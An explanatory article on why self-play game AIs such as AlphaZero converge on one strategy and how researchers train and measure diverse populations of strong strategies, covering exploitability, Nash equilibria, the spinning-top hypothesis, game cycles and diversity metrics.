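# Training game-playing AI to find many strong strategies instead of one

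## What does it mean for a game-playing AI to have one strategy or many?

A game-playing AI is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, poker or the video game StarCraft II. Many of the strongest learn by self-play, which means they play against themselves or their own earlier versions and adjust to the results. This training usually produces one dominant way to play. Some researchers instead want a set of players that are all strong but play differently from one another. They have several reasons for wanting such a set, and they do not always define it the same way.

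### Policies and kinds of game

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current programs the rule is usually a neural network that takes a description of the situation as input and returns the probabilities. Most policies in this field come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which the program receives a number called a reward and changes its policy to collect more reward on average, without being told which moves were good. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the program receives it only when the game ends.

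What counts as a good policy depends on how the players' rewards relate, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts games on that basis. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff, or cooperative, game, all players receive the same reward. The usual test case is Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and score as a team. General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards. They include mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose to stay silent or betray the other. In Murphy's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and three years if both betray. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years.

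### Rock-paper-scissors with numbers

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the remaining ideas in full. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table gives the points of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If a player always chooses rock, the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against that player, is to always choose paper. Paper wins every game, so the always-rock player loses 1 point per game. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent scores against it than under equilibrium play. Equilibrium play is worth 0 in this game, so always-rock has an exploitability of 1 point per game.

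If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response. But it wins only half the games and loses a quarter, so the gain is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point. A player who mixes the three equally wins a third of the games, loses a third and ties a third on average against any opponent, so the exploitability is 0.

If both players in rock-paper-scissors use the equal mixture, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and this is the game's only one. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, although both prisoners would do better by keeping silent. In two-player zero-sum games, however, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a fixed value whatever the opponent does, as Bighashdel, Wang and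 colleagues (2024) explain in *Policy Space Response Oracles*. Exploitability is therefore a sensible measure for chess or poker, but much less so for Overcooked.

Exploitability figures from different papers may not be comparable. Murphy averages the two players' possible gains, while Bighashdel and colleagues add them, so a pair of players who both always choose rock scores 1 under the first convention and 2 under the second. In large games, nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train an opponent to attack the policy and record how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

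An unexploitable policy can also win less than an exploitable one. Suppose an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Always playing paper scores an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a game against this opponent, while playing all three moves equally often averages 0. But always playing paper loses a point a game to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

### One policy can hold several behaviours

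The equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors is a single policy, but it produces three behaviours. An opponent could not tell it apart from a team of three specialists, one for each throw, with a referee who picks one at random before every game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a mixed strategy this way, as a probability distribution over pure strategies, which leave nothing to chance. A single policy can therefore have more than one style. The same holds in longer games. A single chess policy could open with the king's pawn half the time and the queen's pawn the other half, then play sharply after the first and quietly after the second, because the position on the board shows which opening it chose.

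The number of networks is a poor guide to the number of ways of playing. Two networks from separate training runs can play almost alike, and one network can hold several policies if it receives an extra input that selects which player it should be. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) used this method to build a diverse chess team. Counting the ways of playing requires measuring what the policies do.

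### How AlphaZero learns, and why it ends with one policy

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training loop, which can be summarized in four steps.

1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the game's expected result, *v*.
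2. Before each move, a tree search looks ahead from the position, with 800 simulated lines of play during training. Each simulation steers towards moves that have a high estimated value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The share of visits that each move ends up with forms a new, better-informed set of probabilities, *π*.
3. The program plays whole games in this way, with the same network choosing for both sides, and records each final result, *z*.
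4. Training adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and *p* moves closer to *π*. The updated network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimises (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a technical term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part is the error in the predicted result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. For chess, the loop ran through 44 million games in about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, tested each new network against the best one so far and kept it only if it won by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero skips this test and updates one network continually. The same method works for different games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so "one strategy" here means one per game.

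This yields one policy partly because there is one network, which returns one set of probabilities. As the last section showed, one policy could still contain many styles, but the feedback between steps 2 and 4 works against that. The search gives more visits to moves that already have a high probability and a good value, and the network then learns to give those moves an even higher probability. Nothing in the formula rewards the network for continuing to play a second, equally good line. To explore during training, AlphaZero draws its early moves at random, in proportion to their visits, and mixes noise into the network's probabilities so that the games vary. In evaluation games, it plays the move with the most visits.

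*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) measures this narrowing. Before training, the network gave each of White's twenty possible first moves the same probability, so the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three separate runs, about what seven or eight equally likely moves would give. Some of the remaining spread comes from the noise in the training games.

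The preferences are much sharper deeper into the game. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move, Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence and a pawn move to the square a6. Four training runs differed only in their random starting point. Two of them put 93% and 89% of the probability on the Berlin, and the other two put 89% and 86% on the pawn move. Chess theorists see no major difference in quality between the replies, so chance in training decided which of two good answers each run largely settled on. This evidence covers only one position and four runs, but it fits Zahavy and colleagues' explanation that chess is too large for AlphaZero to solve, so it arrives at one particular near-optimal solution, which depends on its memory, computing power and training experience.

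In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of the program's games, as saying that it plays in its own recognisable way whatever the opening or kind of position. A program with a single style can still play many openings well. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, in matches that started from each of the twelve most popular human openings.

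### Elo ratings

Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score when they play each other. If A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 50 points gives 57% and a lead of 100 gives 64%. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compares two stages of AlphaZero's training with a larger gap. In sharp openings, the network from step 64,000 won 82.3% of its games against the network from step 32,000 and drew 13.6%, which is a score of about 89%, or a lead of 365 points.

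Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot capture who beats whom in some games. If the three rock-paper-scissors specialists play a tournament, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between any two of them, although the winner of each game is certain. Elo also measures only how well a player does against the opponents it has faced, so a highly rated player can still be very exploitable, meaning that it would do badly against the opponent best suited to beat it.

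### Three aims that people confuse

A population is a set of policies that researchers train together or keep as training opponents. Researchers train diverse populations for quite different purposes, and work on StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands an army of one of three "races", includes an example of each.

The first aim is to produce one strong final player by training it against a population of others. In October 2019 DeepMind (2019) presented a version of its StarCraft II program AlphaStar that used a single neural network for each race. Each network had trained in a "league" of opponents, including some that trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main player. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat the main agent as the final AlphaStar strategy. Diversity was a means of training, and it is judged by how well the final player performs.

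A second aim is to keep several distinct players and choose among them at play time. In January 2019, DeepMind (2019) described an earlier version of AlphaStar that worked this way. Its league produced a "Nash distribution" of agents, a mixture weighted as in an equilibrium, to face professional players. Zahavy and colleagues took the same approach with their chess team. The choice matters as much as the players, because a team gains nothing from a member that finds the winning move if the program follows a different member.

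The third aim is a single policy that adapts to its opponent. A simple example is tit-for-tat, a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that copies the other player's last move. The rule is fixed, but it responds differently to a cooperator and a betrayer. Learned versions often include an opponent model. In one design that Murphy describes, a network learns to predict the other player's actions from the game so far, and the policy receives a compressed summary of what the network has learned. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* combines the first aim with the third by adding opponent modelling to an AlphaStar-style league, so that agents respond to the opponent's strategy during the game. An adaptive policy needs time to observe its opponent, and it carries the same risk as in the 60%-rock example, where a player who leans towards paper to punish rock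 becomes open to scissors.

Evidence for one of these aims does not necessarily support another. If training in a varied league produces a stronger single player, it is still unclear whether keeping the whole league at play time would add anything, or whether that player can adapt to unfamiliar players.

Researchers' stated reasons for wanting diversity vary with their aims. In games where strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, training only against the latest opponent can go in circles, and training against a population makes progress more reliable. A player that has trained against many styles may be harder to exploit. Players with different blind spots may together solve problems that any one of them would miss. In cooperative games, a program that has only worked with copies of itself may rely on habits that a new partner doesn't share.

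## When does a game have a single best way to play?

The best case for a single strategy comes from two-player zero-sum games. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every such game has a value if each player has a finite number of strategies and may choose among them at random. One player has a mixture of strategies that earns at least that value on average against any opponent, and the other has a mixture that holds the first player's average to no more than that value. If both players have the same options, the value is 0. Chess and Go fit this description if each pair of players meets twice and swaps colours, so each game has at least one policy that does not lose on average to any opponent.

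In a small game, finding this policy means solving a set of inequalities. In a symmetric game, every opposing strategy must score 0 or less against the mixture (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*). If a rock-paper-scissors mixture plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then rock scores *s* − *p* against it, paper scores *r* − *s* and scissors scores *p* − *r*. If none of these scores is above 0, then *s* ≤ *p* ≤ *r* ≤ *s*, so the three probabilities must be equal.

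Chess and Go have an even simpler solution in principle. Both players see the whole position, they move in turn and nothing depends on luck. A computer with unlimited time could work backwards from every possible final position and mark a best move in each earlier one. The marked moves would form a single policy with no randomness, and no opponent could beat it over a pair of games in which the players swap sides.

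### Where the argument stops

When players move at the same time or hide information from each other, the unexploitable policy usually has to randomise. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. A player who always uses the same division loses to anyone who knows it. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, point out that an unexploitable player must be equally likely to use any rearrangement of the same troop numbers across the battlefields. The single best policy therefore includes many ways of playing.

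The guarantee also covers only the worst case. As the player who favoured rock showed, an equilibrium policy may win little from a weak opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which a game is changed so that players can force a tie at any time. Always forcing a tie is then an equilibrium strategy, and it is trivial to find. A program that did this would be impossible to exploit, but it would never win and would have learned nothing about the game's other strategies and counter-strategies.

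Most interesting games are also too large to solve. Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for a computer to search them all, even though it has about 10<sup>567</sup> deterministic strategies that behave differently, by Czarnecki and colleagues' count. Nobody can search every position in full-size chess or Go, so programs for those games only approximate the ideal policy.

With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium's average score. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, they average 0 and none of them can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still tossing a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 point per game on average.

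Equilibria are also harder to compute in such games. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, note that with more than two players, or without the zero-sum property, the problem is PPAD-complete, which researchers consider intractable. In cooperative games, two equilibria can also be equally good but incompatible. Two people meeting in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they block each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

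### Rankings and cycles

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, whether self-play leads to the best policy depends on which players tend to beat which. Balduzzi and colleagues write *φ*(*v*, *w*) for the advantage of player *v* over player *w*, which is positive if *v* tends to win. They call a game transitive, in a strict sense, if every player has a rating *f* and *φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). The player with the highest rating then does best against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which opponent a program trains against.

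Elo's formula passes the rating difference through an S-shaped curve. The curve preserves the ranking, but it makes a much weaker opponent useless for training, because the learner already wins almost every game, so a small improvement barely changes the results. Self-play avoids this by always supplying an opponent of about the learner's own strength.

In a cyclic game, each player's average advantage over the others is 0, so a player that beats some opponents loses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3 points, and A and C tie. Counting a 0 for each player against itself, the average results are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The table uses these averages as ratings and shows the part of each result that the ratings don't account for.

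| Match | Actual advantage | Predicted by ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The leftover part is rock-paper-scissors: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin.

Self-play relies on the assumption that a player who has learned to beat its latest opponent has also improved against earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game to show how badly this can fail. Each player is a point in a disc around (0, 0), here with a radius of 1, and the advantage of *v* over *w* is

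*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *v*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>.

Geometrically, each player beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so the best response to a player on the edge is the point a quarter turn clockwise. A program that starts at (1, 0) and always moves to the best response goes to (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1), and then back to (1, 0). Each new player beats the previous one by 1 point, the largest possible margin, but the fourth player loses to the first by the same margin. The fifth player is the same as the first, so the program has made no progress despite winning at every step.

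The disc game has an unexploitable policy, the centre point (0, 0), but it ties with everyone and so never wins. Three players evenly spaced around the edge form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and so do three players near the centre. An equal mixture of either trio is worth 0, but the trio on the edge can beat a predictable opponent by much more. For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues judge whole populations instead of looking for a single best player.

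They also compared self-play with three versions of PSRO, which grows a population of agents by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of its members. In Blotto, the final self-play agent did worse than all three populations, but the collection of every agent self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of them. Much of the populations' advantage in that game seems to have come from keeping earlier agents.

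### Beating one opponent or several

Suppose a game has four strategies. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D beats all three. The table gives the result for the strategy in each row.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that only has to beat its last opponent can move from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. D would have been a valid choice at every step, but the rule doesn't favour it. If D is harder to find than the others, the learner may cycle forever.

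If the learner must beat all of A, B and C, it has to find a new strategy, D, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. In this small game, remembering two opponents would be enough to make D necessary, because no member of the cycle beats both of the others. Larger sets of strategies that counter one another can require the learner to remember more opponents.

This only works because D exists. Without D, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and no strategy beats all three, however many opponents the learner keeps in memory. The practical question is whether games like chess and StarCraft II have something like D that beats the strategies in their cycles.

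### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed that games people enjoy usually have a single best way to play. Players of these games improve with practice, so stronger players reliably beat much weaker ones. But players of similar skill have different styles, and some styles do well against others. The researchers expected style to matter less as skill rises, until only a few excellent strategies remain. They also expected few strategies at the lowest skill level, because few lose to everything. A plot with skill as height and the number of strategies that counter one another as width would look like a spinning top.

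They introduced Nash clustering to measure the shape. The procedure computes an equilibrium from a table of results between all available strategies. Every strategy with a probability above 0 in that equilibrium goes into the top cluster. The procedure then removes those strategies and repeats the process on the rest to form each later cluster until no strategies are left. In the four-strategy game, D forms the top cluster alone, and A, B and C form the next. A cluster's rank indicates skill, and its size indicates the variety at that skill level. If a game has several equilibria, the researchers choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, which is always unique.

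Each cluster does at least as well as any cluster below it when both sides play their best mixtures of strategies. However, an individual strategy in a high cluster can still lose to one in a lower cluster.

If a training population contains every member of a cluster, a new strategy that beats each of them must belong to a higher cluster, so training has made progress. This is because the cluster's equilibrium mixture never loses on average to a strategy from the same cluster or a lower one, but a strategy that beats every member also beats any mixture of them.

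This is a more general version of having to beat A, B and C together, and it is the main theoretical argument for diverse populations in these games. Its practical use is limited because a trainer cannot know how large the clusters are without searching the whole game. Sanjaya and colleagues add that it guarantees only one step of improvement, because the next population may not cover a full cluster.

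### Cycles of 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that games with many moves contain enormous cycles. Their proof gives each strategy a number, which both players signal through their moves at the start of a game. A fixed table then determines which of them should win, and both play to produce that result. If each player can signal *n* bits while winning and losing are both still possible, then 2<sup>*n*</sup> strategies can have any pattern of wins and losses among them, including one giant cycle.

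In Go, each player can fill their own half of the board, and the order in which a player fills those 180 points can carry about 1,000 bits of information. The result is still undecided at the end, because the centre point is empty and either player can resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Ten minutes of a game such as StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move ends the game.

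Nobody would play Go this way, and these strategies are weak by any normal standard. The theorem proves that long cycles exist, but not that they become rare among the strongest strategies. Its practical lesson is that trainers should not try to create variety by telling agents to lose to certain opponents, because there are too many ways to lose from which the opponents learn nothing.

A separate calculation for tic-tac-toe supports the idea of a narrow top more directly. Among players that look a fixed number of moves ahead, the cycle length that the theorem guarantees fell rapidly as that number increased. The calculation covers every such strategy rather than a sample.

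### Tests on nine games

The main tests used StarCraft II and eight small board games: Hex, two sizes each of Go and Quoridor, tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, and Connect Four. For each board game, Czarnecki and colleagues generated 2,000 players from two standard search methods, varying how far the search looked ahead and running each setting with 50 random seeds. Some players tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest play, at the bottom of the spinning top. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 players per game.

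In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the weakest and strongest levels. However, the strongest levels did not always contain just one strategy. On a 3×3 Go board, they contained several.

The researchers then simulated training on these tables of results. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a strategy that beat the population on average. If several qualified, they took the weakest, because real learning methods also tend to find answers that are only just good enough. Small populations cycled through the same strategies. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

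Some games did not fit this pattern. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, so better play required more variety. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists invented such games for study and that people don't play them for fun. But Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, seemed to have a shape like Blotto's. This leaves some doubt about whether full poker, Stratego and other popular games with hidden information fit the pattern.

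The results for the games that did fit also call for caution. A thousand players is a tiny sample of the possible strategies, and the way the researchers made them may have helped produce the shape. In the main search method, the random seed determines the move only if the search has not reached the end of the game. Players that search further depend less on the seed, so the strongest players in the sample were likely to resemble one another.

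The same spinning-top shape appeared in a random game the researchers built. They drew each strategy's rating from a bell curve and added random noise to each match-up. The middle was wide simply because most of the ratings fell there. The shape alone therefore does not show that mid-level players have richer styles.

The StarCraft II data come from about 900 agents in AlphaStar's league, where later agents trained to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily the game. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reports that cyclic match-ups were most common among agents from the middle of training, as the hypothesis predicts. This analysis also used the AlphaStar league, so it is not independent evidence about StarCraft II.

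### Human chess games

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion game records from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 games from each month on Lichess. They divided the players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and calculated how well each band scored against every other. They measured non-transitivity by the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles passing through each band.

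Both measures peaked at Lichess ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. In simulated training on these tables, populations of 50 or more converged, which fits with the clusters never being much larger than 50. Most players on the sites are also rated between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people may get stuck at this level because they have to learn to handle so many different styles. That is a reasonable guess, but their data show only that the two peaks coincide.

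This is weaker evidence about styles than it appears. A rating band contains thousands of people who may play in completely different ways, and the method averages them into one strategy. If the sample contained no games between two bands, the researchers filled the gap with the score that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions are always transitive. Gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where few people play, so this step may have helped narrow both ends. Neighbouring bands are also almost equal in strength, so a few chance results can decide which one counts as the winner, and a handful of these accidents can create a cycle.

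Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead, using more than 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player had a rating of at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs that had met more than 80 times, their method found a fully transitive game. This fits a spinning top with a narrow upper end, but it also suggests that some apparent cycles in sparser data are noise. The data can't show whether the same is true of average players. StarCraft II tournament results were less transitive than the chess results, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

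Cycles also distort ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that if results do not fit a single scale, the final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If A and C never play each other, A ends up 191 points above B and 382 above C. If A then stops playing B and plays C instead, B ends up first and A last, even though no player's ability has changed.

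Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues show that a player who narrowly beats everyone can receive a lower rating than a rival who loses to that player but beats the rest by wide margins. Sanjaya and colleagues partly guard against these problems by repeating their analysis with win rates in place of Elo, and find the same shape.

### Does variety matter less near the top?

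If the hypothesis is right, a program needs less diversity as it gets stronger, because it has fewer counter-strategies left to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues use this idea to explain why successful projects needed such different training methods. Tree search, or early training on human games, lets a program start well above the widest part of the top. AlphaZero, which has a powerful search, needed only self-play. AlphaStar's developers used a league for StarCraft II, where, as Bertrand and colleagues recount, programs trained by self-play tended to lose the ability to beat earlier opponents.

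Later evidence for a narrow top is mixed. *JiangJun* analysed over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most non-transitivity in the middle, where win rates were between 0.4 and 0.6.<br>

*JiangJun* (2023) presents this as confirming the hypothesis, although all the games came from one website. *α-Rank* (2019) compared versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and found that the strongest dominated all the others, with no cycles. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found non-transitive results among Go programs.

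Cebra and Strang (2024) offer a rival explanation for why strong players form a neat ranking. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* shows that similar players tend to form a ranking whatever their level. If small changes in a player cause only small changes in results, then one player's advantage over a similar player is nearly the difference between their ratings. As the players become more alike, the cyclic part of that advantage shrinks faster than the transitive part. The exception is a group gathered around an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, where the rating differences also vanish and cycles can survive.

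In the disc game, players can be ranked in some regions but not in others. Within 0.1 of the point (1, 0), the lower of two players usually wins, by about the difference in height, and the cyclic part is never more than 0.01. Around the centre, players can't be ranked this way because even the closest neighbours form cycles.

Cebra and Strang also simulated evolving populations, in which successful players leave slightly altered copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cyclic share of the results quickly fell to 0. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve, the share settled at about 10%, but it stayed at around 40% when the copies varied ten times as much.

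Self-play often produces players that are very similar. If there are no cycles among them, the game may have few or no cycles among its strongest strategies, or training may have failed to find the strategies that would complete a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better strategy.

In Go, three kinds of player form a cycle in which each can beat the next. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent, trained specifically to attack KataGo, that won 973 of 1,000 games against a version that simulated 4,096 lines of play per move. Yet amateurs can beat such attackers, as Cebra and Strang note, and KataGo easily beats amateurs.

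This does not refute the spinning-top hypothesis, since Nash clustering allows a strong strategy to lose to a much weaker one, and KataGo is not an equilibrium policy. But it predicts little need for variety only when play is nearly perfect, and a program can be far better than any human without playing nearly perfectly.

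## How can we tell whether two strategies are really different?

Anyone who wants a varied population needs a way to measure variety, and researchers don't agree on one. Some measure behavioural diversity, which is how much policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take. Others measure response diversity, which is how much policies differ in their scores against a range of opponents.

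How differently two strategies behave doesn't always match how different their results are. Two chess programs could have very different styles and still both score 60% against every opponent. Conversely, a slight change in a policy can make a huge difference to its reward, as in the maze example that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) give in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*.

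### Comparing actions

The most direct method is to put two policies in the same situations and compare their choices. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, write measures of this kind as

*D*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>) = average over states *s* of *d*(*π*<sub>1</sub>(·|*s*), *π*<sub>2</sub>(·|*s*)),

where *π*(·|*s*) is the list of probabilities that a policy gives to the actions in state *s*, and *d* is some distance between two such lists.

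The simplest *d* is 0 if the policies choose the same action and 1 if they don't. The average is then the share of states in which they choose differently, known as the Hamming distance. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses it to compare 80 trained policies with four families of hand-written ones, in states that came up when these policies played with a partner that moved at random. The choice of states affects the result, because two policies that agree in states reached with a random partner might disagree in states reached with a competent one.

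A common way to compare policies that randomise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the probabilities that the first and second policies take action *a*. It is 0 if the policies are identical, but infinite if the first ever takes an action that the second never takes. A player who throws rock 99.9% of the time and paper otherwise is therefore infinitely far from one who always throws rock. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method called ADAP that avoids infinite values by averaging exp(−KL), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for identical policies.

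The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids it by comparing each policy with the average of the group. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) writes it, for *n* policies in a state *s*, as

JSD(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*|*s*) log(*π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*|*s*)/*m*(*a*|*s*)),

where *m* is the average of the policies' probabilities. If one player always throws rock and another always throws paper, each gives probability 1 to a throw whose average probability is 1/2. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the most that two policies can reach.

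Researchers often score a whole population by averaging the distances between all pairs. System Neural Diversity, which *Graph-SND* (2026) describes, does this for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to push. It compares two agents using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one agent's action distribution into the other's.

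The average distance between pairs of strategies is a poor measure of how many ways of playing a population has. With the Hamming distance, a population of rock and paper scores 1, because the two strategies always differ. Adding scissors leaves the score at 1, although there are now three throws instead of two. Adding a second rock to the original pair lowers the score to 2/3, although the population still contains both throws.

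A more serious weakness is that many differences in action have no effect. Fu and colleagues give an example from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. A player standing idle at the back can act at random without affecting the attack. Two teams with the same strategy then look very different on an action-based measure, and a program trained to increase the measure could do so just by making that player's actions more random.

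### Comparing whole games

In many games the players can't see everything, so a sensible choice depends on what has happened so far. For this reason Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare trajectories, which are complete records of the states and actions in a game. Their measure, TrajeDi, starts by asking how likely policy *i* was to take the actions in a trajectory *τ*, with most weight on the actions near time *t*:

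*δ*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>(*τ*) = the product over all times *t*′ of *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*′</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*′</sub>), each raised to the power *γ*<sup>|*t*−*t*′|</sup>.

The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1. If *m*<sub>*t*</sub>(*τ*) is the average of these quantities over the *n* policies, and *T* is the length of the game, the diversity is

JSD<sub>*γ*</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*τ*</sub> P(*τ*|*π*<sub>*i*</sub>) (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log(*δ*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>(*τ*)/*m*<sub>*t*</sub>(*τ*)).

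When *γ* is 1, the measure is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policies' distributions over whole trajectories. When *γ* is 0, the measure at each moment depends only on the action taken then.

The choice of *γ* greatly affects the score. Suppose two policies always make different first moves in a 100-move game and then choose identically in every position. With *γ* = 1, the first move is enough to identify which policy played the game, so the pair gets the maximum score of log 2. Lupu and colleagues warn that policies can reach the maximum score through trivial differences like this. With *γ* = 0, the score is only a hundredth as large, because the other 99 moves contribute nothing. The low score is sensible if the first move was unimportant. If that move decided the rest of the game, *γ* = 0 hides the difference that mattered, and the formula provides no way to tell which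 case applies. Researchers still use TrajeDi, for example in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026).

### Comparing the situations that policies reach

A policy's occupancy measure describes how often it reaches each state and what it does there. Liu and colleagues define it as

*ρ*(*s*, *a*) = *π*(*a*|*s*) × (1 − *γ*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> P(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *s*).

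Here *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight, and the factor 1 − *γ* makes the weights sum to 1. The distance between two policies is a divergence, such as KL, between their occupancies. In a game with other players, the occupancy also depends on how they play. If an opponent never creates a certain kind of position, the distance doesn't reflect any difference in how the two policies would handle it.

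Nobody can compute the occupancy exactly in a large game, so Liu and colleagues estimate how unfamiliar a policy's behaviour is. Using states and actions from existing policies, they train one neural network to copy the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on familiar examples and tends to be wrong on unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests that a new policy behaves differently from the existing ones.

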